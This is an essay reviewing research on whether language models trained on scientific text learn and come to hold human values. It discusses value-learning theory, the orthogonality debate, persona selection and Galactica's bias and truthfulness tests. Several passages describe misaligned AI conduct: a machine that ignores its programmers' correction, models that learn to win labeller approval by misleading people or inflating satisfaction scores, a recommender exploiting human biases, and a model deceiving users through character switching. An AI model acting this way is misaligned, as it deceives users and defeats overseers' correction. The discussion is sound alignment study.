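A language model trained on papers would have more than behaviour to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that looking inside a person might help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, which only four tens could beat. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. She calls in both cases, but someone who could read the steps of her reasoning as a computer program would know which she wanted. It is difficult to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Neuroscience papers offer answers to such questions, but the answers usually come from experiments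 in which people do tasks whose purpose the experimenter already knows.

Papers also contain sentences such as "patients preferred A because it caused less nausea". Writing such a sentence is behaviour too, and the theorem covers it, since authors could in principle be lying or systematically wrong about their patients. But the theorem assumes that the learner can already predict behaviour perfectly, including what people say is good or bad. Knowing a value here means predicting those statements correctly, which a language model can learn to do without determining which planner and reward produced them. The model needs an assumption about the planner and reward only when someone asks for the patients' true values in order to act on them.

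A corpus of papers is a better source for learning values than a film of the patients it describes, because the researchers who wrote it have already applied their own assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong argue that value learning has to be at least "semi-supervised", meaning that some of the data must come with normative assumptions as labels. One such assumption is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They add that programmers may build in such assumptions without noticing when they give data labels that seem obvious. Scientific authors do much the same when they write that a patient "failed" to take a medicine or that an investor made an "error". A model could learn from these words which behaviour researchers think reflects a person's wishes and which they consider a mistake.

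### What an unbroken vase reveals

With a suitable assumption, a learner can infer a surprising amount from very little evidence. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed that people have already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking about the room for some time, infers that she has been taking care not to break it, and goes around the vase.

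For each reward function Alice might have, the algorithm works out all the routes she might have taken and adds up the probabilities of those that end with the room as the robot finds it. It then chooses the reward function that makes this state of the room most probable, after allowing for how plausible each function was to begin with. An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has crossed the room many times. Suppose that someone who did not care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings, and someone who cared would do so on one in a hundred. After one crossing, the vase is about twice as likely to be intact if Alice cares about it than if she does not. After ten crossings, it is more than 900 times as likely.

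In small simulated rooms, the algorithm could also infer tasks from traces of earlier work. It picked apples after seeing some already in a basket. When a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the other battery. Two rival methods that penalised side effects in general also avoided breaking the vase, but neither picked the apples, and both treated using a battery as damage. Shah and colleagues' algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes. It did avoid this vase when the robot was unsure where Alice had started.

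All this assumes that Alice is roughly rational, with the same kind of random error as in the treatment formula. If she had hated the vase but been very bad at breaking things, she would have left the room in the same state. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot complete knowledge of how the room worked and a list of features that might matter, which they describe as unrealistic assumptions. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed the need for both in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* by training neural networks to represent the features and to simulate human actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. However, the snapshot came from a demonstrator that was as good at the skill as possible, so they still relied on the assumption about rationality.

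The same reasoning might recover some values from what is missing in the scientific literature. Linguists could learn a great deal by raising infants who never hear speech, but modern journals do not report such experiments. A learner that assumed linguists want informative results could conclude that something else they value stopped them. This might partly make up for the lack of papers about experiments that researchers abandoned on ethical grounds. It would fail, as with the distant vase, for procedures that nobody can yet perform, since the absence of papers about them does not show that anyone disapproves. Shah and colleagues also point out that a learner that looked only for the results of human effort would miss that people value the oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there.

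### Human values as one more empirical question

Some alignment researchers are optimistic for a more general reason. A system that can do science has to compare rival hypotheses, update its confidence as evidence comes in, and find cheap, safe experiments that tell the hypotheses apart. It also has to notice when it is using a model outside its tested range, as when a formula for small doses stops working for large ones. What people want is a complicated empirical matter, like economics or psychology, so a system that was good enough at science and was trying to do what people want would study human preferences with the same methods. Where it remained unsure, it would avoid drastic actions, because it could be wrong about how much people would like the results.

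This is a fair answer to the common worry that a machine will learn a rough measure of human welfare and then pursue it in situations where the measure no longer works. An able scientist would treat the measure as provisional. Ordinary research can also investigate much of what people want to know about values, including which side effects patients mind most and whether they regret their choices a year later.

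But the argument assumes a system that already tries to do what people want. It gives no reason to think that reading science, or being good at it, would produce that aim. A system with any other aim could use the same findings to predict how people will react. Whether someone could direct a system's aims at a concept of human values it has learned is a separate question, which alignment researchers call the pointers problem.

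The argument also assumes that experiments can distinguish between the hypotheses. Experiments can show whether patients choose A more often after reading a clearer leaflet, but all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations predict the same result. An agent that cautiously gave equal weight to d = 0.85 and d = −0.85 would calculate an average preference of zero and have no reason to recommend either treatment, even after a thousand more studies. Scientists avoid this problem by never giving the reversed hypothesis any weight. A system trained on their papers might well do the same, but it would then have learned a normative assumption from them along with the facts.

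### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Even a sensible assumption can mislead a system about what people value. Gorman and Armstrong are concerned with systems that mistake people's irrational habits for their values and then cater to those habits. They cite an experiment in which website users clicked more when they could not find what they wanted. A system that took clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have made the site worse.

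To study this, they simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of a thousand and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If ΔR is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δp the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the user watches to the end with probability

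exp(−ΔR² − Δp²).

The user's benefit depends only on the preferences, and equals 10 − 100 × ΔR² compared with doing something else. A system that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off each time. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish 46 per cent, and left them about 3 points better off. Anyone who inferred preferences from viewing figures would have chosen the first system.

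Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation supports this only weakly, because they assumed that exploiting an irrationality brings the user no benefit. The concern still applies to scientific text, because psychologists and marketing researchers have described human biases in great detail. A model needs this information to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and would need the same information to manipulate them.

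Psychology can make the model of human choice more accurate, but it will never make it exact. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore asked, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, how much a small error matters. Of the three standard models they studied, one assumes that people choose perfectly, and the other two add different kinds of random variation. If one of those two is exactly right, little ambiguity about the reward remains, as long as the learner uses its findings only in the environment it observed. But none of the three models can guarantee good results in a new environment, where actions have different consequences. This is a serious restriction for a system that learns values, because we care most about new situations.

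A small error in the discount factor, which is how much a person values a benefit one step later compared with the same benefit now, can also have large effects. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the learner's discount factor is arbitrarily close to the true one. For example, a reward function might give 990 points for entering a hospital and take away 1,000 on leaving, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth 990 at the time of entry and cancels the gain, so a learner that assumes 0.99 cannot tell whether the person has these rewards. With a factor of 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, so each visit gives a net gain of 10 points. If the person's real concerns are worth about one point each, a planner that used 0.98 with this reward function would keep sending them in and out of the hospital.

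These are worst cases, and a learner with any common sense would be unlikely to choose such a strange reward function. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Better psychology should therefore usually help, though this isn't guaranteed. Skalse and Abate also assumed unlimited observations, so their negative results do not come from a shortage of data, and a larger corpus of the same kind would not overcome them.

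### Assumptions that science could supply

A scientific corpus contains many candidates for the missing assumptions. The economic theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, treats people's choices as showing what they prefer. Behavioural economists have added corrections for known biases, such as a tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Medical researchers often give more weight to choices patients make after someone has explained the risks. A model trained on all this work would have extensive information about how choices relate to values, whereas the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has none.

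The assumptions conflict. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients chose treatment A when the leaflet gave survival rates, but only 40 per cent did when it gave the same figures as death rates. With b at 1, the first result implies a preference for A of 0.85 and the second a preference for B of 0.41. One researcher might say that the survival figures made patients too hopeful, and another that the death rates frightened them. A third might pool the two groups, which, if they are equally large, gives 55 per cent for A and a preference of 0.20. A fourth could reasonably say that the patients had no settled preference until they saw a leaflet. Further studies could establish which leaflet patients understand better or which choice they regret less, but not that understanding or lack of regret makes a choice count as the patient's own.

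Experts cannot always settle such conflicts by appealing to rationality, because people also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann recount that when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling, people differed on which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model could adopt the position most economists hold, but "follow the majority of economists" would be another normative assumption. The model would also adopt any mistake that most economists share.

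An even earlier choice is whether to describe values as preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), describing them this way is the dominant approach in the theory and practice of making AI serve human ends, although its supporters admit that some preferences are antisocial and that preferences change. A corpus that included philosophy would offer alternatives, such as theories on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. On such a theory, a treatment that saves a patient's sight might be the better one even if most patients refuse it.

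A model can predict text well without choosing between these assumptions. It can continue an economics paper as an economist would and a paper on patient care as a nurse would. But when a patient asks which treatment to have, the model's answer will reflect one assumption or another, even though nothing in the papers established that it was the right one to use. The model may favor that assumption because of the persona it has adopted, the wording of the question or its post-training.

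## Arguments about the step from knowing values to holding them

Suppose a model has read enough papers to predict accurately what patients, nurses and economists would each call good. An optimist might expect the model to come to hold the values it knows, and so become good itself. This argument has three premises: predicting human writing well requires a representation of what people value, the model can use this representation to make choices as well as predictions, and training will make it do so. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, but the other two also have limits, especially for a model that has read mainly science.

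### What prediction requires

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows how prediction can depend on understanding people. A base model from the AI company Anthropic completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what each of them wanted and what David was willing to do to a friend.

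Predicting scientific text sometimes requires similar knowledge of values. A model will better predict a paper on allocating donor kidneys if it can anticipate which schemes readers will consider unfair. But the model only needs to know as much about a value as the text reveals, and most of a paper on polymers reveals nothing about values.

There is good evidence that what a model learns about other people can also direct its own conduct. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and others on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm became active when the model read text in which people showed those traits. When the researchers activated the features artificially, the assistant began to behave in the same ways. But because the researchers had to intervene, this does not show that a feature for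 kindness will direct a model's conduct without help.

### The genie that knows but does not care

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a machine that resets time until events match the user's description. If the user's mother is trapped in a burning building and the user wishes for her to be far from its centre, the machine could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. Adding a button for the user to press if they regret the result does not help. The machine avoids outcomes in which the user presses the button, and these do not include one in which a falling beam kills the user first.

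An intelligent machine would understand a wish as a fact about the user, but would still choose by whatever goal its builders had given it. This is the standard answer to the objection that a more intelligent machine would know what the user meant. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave it in a 2013 essay titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes a machine with the goal of making people happy that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but does not change its behaviour. The builders also cannot leave the choice of goal to the machine's later, wiser self, because the goal it starts with will determine what that later self tries to do.

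Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), therefore discussed how to build a system that learns what to value, for example from labelled examples. MIRI used an analogy in its research agenda, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), to explain why intelligence alone would not be enough. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction do not adopt that "purpose" as their own or conclude that contraception is wrong.

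The analogy with natural selection is weak because natural selection shaped human desires long before anyone had the concept of reproductive success, so it could not have attached a desire to that concept. A language model already has concepts of human welfare and consent when post-training begins, and post-training might teach it to base its choices on them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a machine could be a superb chemist whose only goal is to make paperclips. If Bostrom is right, perfect knowledge of ethics does not guarantee good conduct. But the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not how often a given kind of training would produce one like the paperclip maker's.

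Researchers at MIRI have a reason to think training will often fail to produce good values. A model with a false belief about chemistry will make bad predictions, and training will correct the belief. Better reasoning will also correct many false beliefs at once. But a model that is indifferent to suffering can predict the boiling point of ethanol, or a moral philosopher's next sentence, as well as any other model. This argument seems right for pretraining.

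Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in discussing Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, which imagines giving an AI something like a human childhood. Byrnes considers an AI that learns purely by predicting what it sees and hears in a loving family. If its designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal does not help it predict what other people say. It would say "I'm hungry" when other people were likely to say so.

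Post-training, by contrast, rewards conduct, and developers can penalise a callous answer as easily as a false one. But several dispositions may earn the same reward. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a child whose parents punish him for taking a cookie. He might learn never to steal, or only not to steal when he is likely to get caught. Alexander suggests that a five-year-old might settle on the honest rule because he is so bad at judging when he will get caught, and then never revise it. A weak model that failed at every deception might likewise become honest and stay honest as it grew more capable.

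Yudkowsky replied that the Soviet Union had tried to shape people by reward and punishment and had failed, because people have innate instincts. This argument is less convincing for a language model, which has no evolved instincts. But pretraining gives the model some tendencies before post-training starts, and these might play a similar role.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since restated their position on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that an AI that learns from human writing is more likely to care about human concepts, but say this does not help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their spelling. The monkeys' chances would improve enormously but still be hopeless. In their view, an AI's drives may be loosely connected with words such as "kindness", but good results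 would require it to care in exactly the right way.

The comparison to monkeys typing *Hamlet* assumes much of what it is meant to show. Monkeys type at random, but developers train a model on examples of the conduct they want, and a program trained on *Hamlet* can reproduce the first act. The range of safe motives may also be wider than Yudkowsky and Soares think. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with alien motives might still be reliable enough to reject opportunities to seize power, although its author thinks depending on this would be extremely dangerous.

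### Values as a natural abstraction

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the most developed version of the optimistic argument in *Alignment by Default* (2020). The argument relies on natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different learners would form because they summarise a lot of information about the world. "Tree" is a plausible example. Anyone who knows that an object is a tree can predict that it has roots, grows slowly and will burn, so a botanist from another planet would probably need the concept too.

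If human values are also a natural abstraction, a large predictive model will have a concept of them, since they explain so much of what people do. If developers then train the model on examples that people have labelled good or bad, the easiest way for it to fit the labels may be to reuse that concept. Although the labels will contain mistakes, the model could then learn what people value better than it would from the labels alone. Wentworth thought this plausible but unlikely, and put the chance at about 10 per cent.

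Training could go wrong because the model also has a concept of what the labellers will approve. If the labellers misjudged 200 of 10,000 answers because they preferred a confident tone, the rule "choose what people value" would fit 9,800 of the labels, while "choose what the labellers approve" would fit all 10,000. Unless the second rule is much more complicated, training will tend to favour it. The two rules would lead to the same conduct in most situations but differ when the model could get approval by misleading someone.

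Greater knowledge would not necessarily help a model to hold human values. One reply to Barnett is that as a model's knowledge of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that knowledge, including the bad ones. Suppose that specifying human values takes 20 bits of information, specifying the labellers' approval takes 15, and each extra bit halves the chance that training will find a goal. Training is then 32 times as likely to find approval as human values. If a better model reduces the figures to 10 and 5 bits, the ratio is still 32. Approval would keep this advantage even in a model trained on every published paper, unless the extra papers saved more bits in specifying human values than in specifying approval.

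Viteri is more confident that values converge. He argues that if octopuses had invented the kind of neural network behind today's language models, they would have reasonably human values by then, because the invention would have required computers, factories and worldwide trade, and therefore cooperation on a huge scale. But he admits he has not shown that such cooperation amounts to human values, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also be well coordinated. He also expects AI systems to become powerful before the pressure to cooperate has made them wise. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect good values in a model that has only read about cooperation.

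Wentworth himself described a further difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things in their own picture of the world, not things they directly observe. For example, a woman may want her brother to be happy, not just to see him smile. To make an AI care about the same thing, its designers would have to find what corresponds to the brother's happiness in the AI's picture of the world. There may be several candidates, or none. If she also wants her late grandfather's spirit to be at peace, a model trained on science may represent her belief in the spirit but have nothing that corresponds to the spirit itself.

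A scientific corpus could make some of these choices harder. Psychologists measure well-being through questionnaires about mood or life satisfaction, and economists often use income or years of healthy life. A model trained on their papers might have a very detailed concept of a satisfaction score and a much vaguer one of a life going well. If post-training led the model to base its choices on the score, it might try to persuade people to give higher ratings. Novels and letters would give it other ways to represent happiness, though it would still be unclear which one the model would use after post-training.

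### The dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, made this old argument more concrete. It could answer ordinary ethical questions sensibly, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. By his reading, they had expected it to be hard to specify a function that measures how good any outcome is, and separately hard to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. GPT-4 seemed close to providing the function, one that would judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

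Barnett argued that developers could now consult GPT-4's knowledge of human values. GPT-4 answered when someone asked whether an outcome was good, whereas a machine that merely understood people might lie to them or say nothing. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human approval. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because it made them hard to put into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. Another reply was that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett objected that a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part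 of the system and share all its information.

The two sides also meant different things by human values. GPT-4 could report the judgements people make when asked. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, and a standard that would survive a powerful search for loopholes. A model can give good moral advice and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose a model rates plans correctly 999 times in 1,000, and a planner searches a million plans for the one with the highest rating. About 1,000 of the ratings will be wrong. If some of them greatly overrate bad plans, the planner will probably choose one of those plans.

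In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality without caring about it, but he found it more plausible that its good behaviour generalised much as a person's would. Other participants asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 was merely predicting. That is a fair challenge to MIRI, because knowing that a model started as a predictor does not tell us what post-training has done to it.

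Later evidence is less favourable to Barnett. In the farming game HarvestBench, models that had spared nearly all the animals ran over most of them once the briefing no longer mentioned morality. Sensible answers to ethical questions poorly predicted how these newer models acted when given another task. But like GPT-4, they were trained on all kinds of text and then post-trained, so their conduct, good or bad, cannot be attributed to scientific writing.

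### Moral judgement and motivation

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Internalists think a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational person. On their view, someone who says she ought to give money to famine relief but feels no inclination to give has not really made the judgement. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to do what is right, which a person could lack.

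David Brink defended externalism in the 1980s by appealing to the amoralist, who agrees that lying is wrong, understands what this means and sees no reason to care. If such a person is possible, someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. R. M. Hare had earlier suggested a reply that internalists still use. On his view, people like the amoralist use "wrong" in inverted commas, meaning only that other people call lying wrong.

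In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine to name colours correctly. We might doubt that this person really judges a tomato to be red, even though she always uses the word correctly. Smith argued that correct use of moral words likewise does not settle whether the amoralist makes moral judgements.

Internalism holds that moral judgements always motivate whoever makes them. If so, a model that makes correct moral judgements should also be inclined to act well, which would close the gap between knowing a value and holding it. This argument applies only if the model makes moral judgements of its own. A model that writes "it would be wrong to operate without anaesthetic" may only be predicting what a veterinary author would write. That would be what Hare called an inverted-commas use of "wrong", and internalism does not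 imply that such uses motivate anyone. For internalists, part of the evidence for whether a model makes its own moral judgements is whether they move it to act, which is what the argument was meant to show.

Bostrom noted that his thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate every fully rational being that grasps them. A machine might be excellent at planning and still lack some ability needed to grasp those facts.

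However, Smith's work suggests a useful experiment. He observed that when a good person's judgement changes, her motives change too. For example, someone who is persuaded to support another party will normally want to vote for it. Researchers could give a model strong new evidence that octopuses feel pain, check that its stated judgement has changed, and then ask it for an experimental protocol without mentioning welfare. If the model added pain relief in this and other tasks where its judgement had changed, its judgements would do more than describe other people's opinions.

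### Ethics professors and psychopaths

Ethics professors know a great deal about moral arguments, so their behavior is a partial test of whether such knowledge improves conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them in the United States, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight topics, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against more direct evidence. They also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, to see who would reply.

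Ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions. For example, 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not clearly lower than in the other groups. All three groups answered about 60 per cent of the emails. Ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both comparison groups on any of the eight matters.

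Much of this evidence came from the professors' own reports. People who struggle to behave well may also be especially drawn to ethics, in which case studying it could have improved their behavior without making it better than their colleagues'. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found no general advantage for ethicists, though the ethicists did report eating less meat.

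A controlled experiment suggests that reading can have some effect on behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read one philosophical article, could watch a video and attended a discussion class. Among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. In the other group, it stayed at 52 per cent.

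These studies give a reason to doubt that adding ethics journals to a corpus would improve a model's conduct as much as its moral vocabulary. They cannot show how large the effect on conduct would be, because the professors and students already had desires and habits when they began to read philosophy, whereas a base model acquires all its tendencies from text. An argument that slightly changes what students eat for lunch might affect a model much more, or not at all.

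Psychopaths come closer to real amoralists. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. In each dilemma, harming someone would save a greater number of people. All three groups thought it less permissible to cause the harm through physical contact, such as pushing, than at a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of judgements was the same as the other groups'.

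With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also inferred how much the psychopaths cared from their diagnosis and crimes, rather than measuring it. James Blair had earlier found that psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions, such as those about dress. Blair's participants may have called every violation serious to make a good impression. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy is weakly associated with unusual moral judgement.

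Psychopaths therefore seem able to make nearly normal moral judgements with very little concern for other people. This supports the idea that a model could know values without holding them. It does not make such a model likely, because psychopaths differ from other people in their emotional responses, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything that plays the role of those responses.

### Acquiring values by playing a character

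The persona selection model describes how a model might come to act on values without first adopting a goal of its own. A base model can play many characters, and post-training selects the one that users mostly interact with, which Marks and colleagues call "the Assistant". If the Assistant is considerate, the model will act considerately, because that is what such a character would do. The genie's problem would then largely disappear, since no separate goal would compete with the values the model knows.

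Some evidence comes from teaching models facts about a character. In an experiment by Berglund and others, a model read many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers later told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. Through this out-of-context learning, the model acted on a fact it had read, but only after the researchers told it which character to play, and the fact was much simpler than a moral value.

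Another experiment shows a difference between a base model and the assistant built from it. Marks and colleagues wrote a message from a user who flips a coin to choose between two tasks. In one version, heads meant a harmless question about dice and tails a plan to poison a city's water supply. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message and so predict the result of the flip. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails one per cent. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

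The base model had presumably read enough to know that poisoning a city is wrong, but this knowledge did not influence its prediction of the coin flip. A preference between the outcomes appeared after post-training, and it affected even text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. However, a good predictor should give a fair coin even odds whatever it values, so the base model's predictions do not prove that it had no moral dispositions. They fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model about many characters' values without making it favour one set.

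This account also bears on an argument about empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a template. Because this process was not fully separate from their own feelings, they came to wince at other people's pain. An AI does not start with a brain like ours, so it cannot use this method and has to learn about human pain from the outside.

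Language models may have a different shortcut from knowing values to holding them. People use the machinery that runs their own minds to model others, but according to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to model others first and then uses the same machinery to produce the Assistant. In support, they cite Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. This makes the Assistant more likely to inherit human traits, but those could include cruelty as well as kindness.

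Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the model is like an operating system on which the character runs, and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the character is a mask, and the model behind it has alien goals that could override the character's. Between these views, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a character who lies, or it might switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switched, each character would be honest, but the system as a whole would still deceive people.

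Nobody appears to have tested which characters a model would learn from science alone, so we can only infer them from what such a corpus contains. The most common character would be a researcher writing a paper, who uses "we", addresses other experts and is careful about evidence. Others would include textbook writers, reviewers, programmers, and doctors describing their patients in case reports. In their writing, these people are often honest and conscientious, but they rarely comfort anyone or decide whether to help a stranger with a doubtful request. A model playing such a researcher might report a confidence interval carefully but miss the distress of a person asking about lethal doses.

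Leaving out fiction would remove many stories about murderous robots, but not every bad example of an AI. Marks and colleagues report that when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". They attribute this to familiar depictions of AI takeover. But Bostrom introduced the paperclip-making AI in academic philosophy, so a corpus of scholarly papers could contain it too.

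A narrow range of characters could also weaken the main reason for expecting post-training to work by selection. Marks and colleagues think that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, because adapting an existing character is simpler than building new goals. This is most plausible when pretraining has supplied a character close to the desired assistant. If the nearest available character is the writer of a methods section, post-training would have to create more of the Assistant's concern for other people. The result would then depend more on the rewards the developers chose, and on whether the model learned to care about people or only to get their approval.

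## What models trained on scientific and textbook material have shown

Some developers have trained models mainly on science, textbooks or code, and a few ran tests that bear on values. Galactica, which Meta released in 2022, came close to having a mostly factual corpus. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The corpus contained 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of them from 48 million papers and abstracts. Academic code supplied another 7 per cent, and reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks 6.5 per cent. Meta did not post-train the models, so the published tests measured what pretraining had produced.

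Taylor and colleagues excluded psychology, philosophy, history, sociology, economics and political science papers from one large source because they doubted their quality. They also excluded journals with words such as "law" or "religion" in their names. This must have removed a good deal of writing about values. But medical papers remained, and so did 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which has articles on moral philosophy and the plots of novels. The corpus also included 358 million tokens of practice tasks, among them nearly 257,000 multiple-choice questions and about 19,000 dialogues. The tasks made up only 0.3 per cent of the text, but they complicate several of the results.

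Galactica is far weaker than current models. *Exploring the Benefits of Domain-Pretraining of Generative Large Language Models for Chemistry* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was retracted because of technical and ethical problems. It is still useful here because its makers tested it for stereotypes, toxic language, truthfulness and moral knowledge.

### Stereotypes and toxic language

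CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. For example, one sentence might describe an old man who cannot work his phone, and the other a young man who cannot work his. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, compared with 69.5 for OPT, a general-purpose model from Meta, and 67.2 for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On gender, Galactica was almost neutral at 51.9. On age, it did worse than both other models, at 69.0, but only 87 pairs concern age, and the difference from OPT is a single pair.

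Taylor and colleagues suggest that scientific text contains fewer stereotypes than the Reddit discussions in OPT's corpus. But ignorance could have the same effect as fairness. A model that has never come across a stereotype will choose between the two sentences more or less at random. If Galactica shared all of OPT's prejudices but guessed on 46 per cent of the pairs, it would score

0.54 × 69.5 + 0.46 × 50 ≈ 60.5.

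StereoSet, another benchmark, offers a partial check. The model compares three continuations of a text, one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. The stereotype score s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the first to the second. The language score l is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. The overall score is

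l × min(s, 100 − s) / 50,

which gives 100 for an ideal model and 50 for one that guesses throughout. Galactica had a stereotype score of 56.2 and OPT one of 59.9, while their language scores were almost the same (75.0 and 74.8). Galactica therefore seems to have understood the sentences about as well as OPT did. It could still have been unaware of particular stereotypes that rarely appear in papers.

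Taylor and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web that often lead models to produce abuse. They generated 25 continuations of each of 5,000 openings and used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each continuation was to be toxic. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than those of the other models, even when the opening was abusive.

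### Truthfulness and invented references

Accuracy is the value that a scientific corpus seems most likely to teach. TruthfulQA tests it with 817 questions that people often get wrong, on health, law, finance and other subjects. In the version Taylor and colleagues used, a model passes a question if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. The largest Galactica model passed 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for OPT and 19 per cent for BLOOM, another general-purpose model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor data cannot be the only reason language models do badly on this test.

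Galactica's references are more revealing, because almost every paper in its corpus cited real works. In one experiment, a version with 6.7 billion parameters had to name the source paper for each of 1,705 machine-learning methods. For papers cited only once in the corpus, the model named the correct paper 13.8 per cent of the time, a different real paper 31.7 per cent of the time, and an invented one 54.5 per cent of the time. For papers cited at least 500 times, it invented none. So even a model trained mainly on properly cited work did not reliably follow the norm of citing real works.

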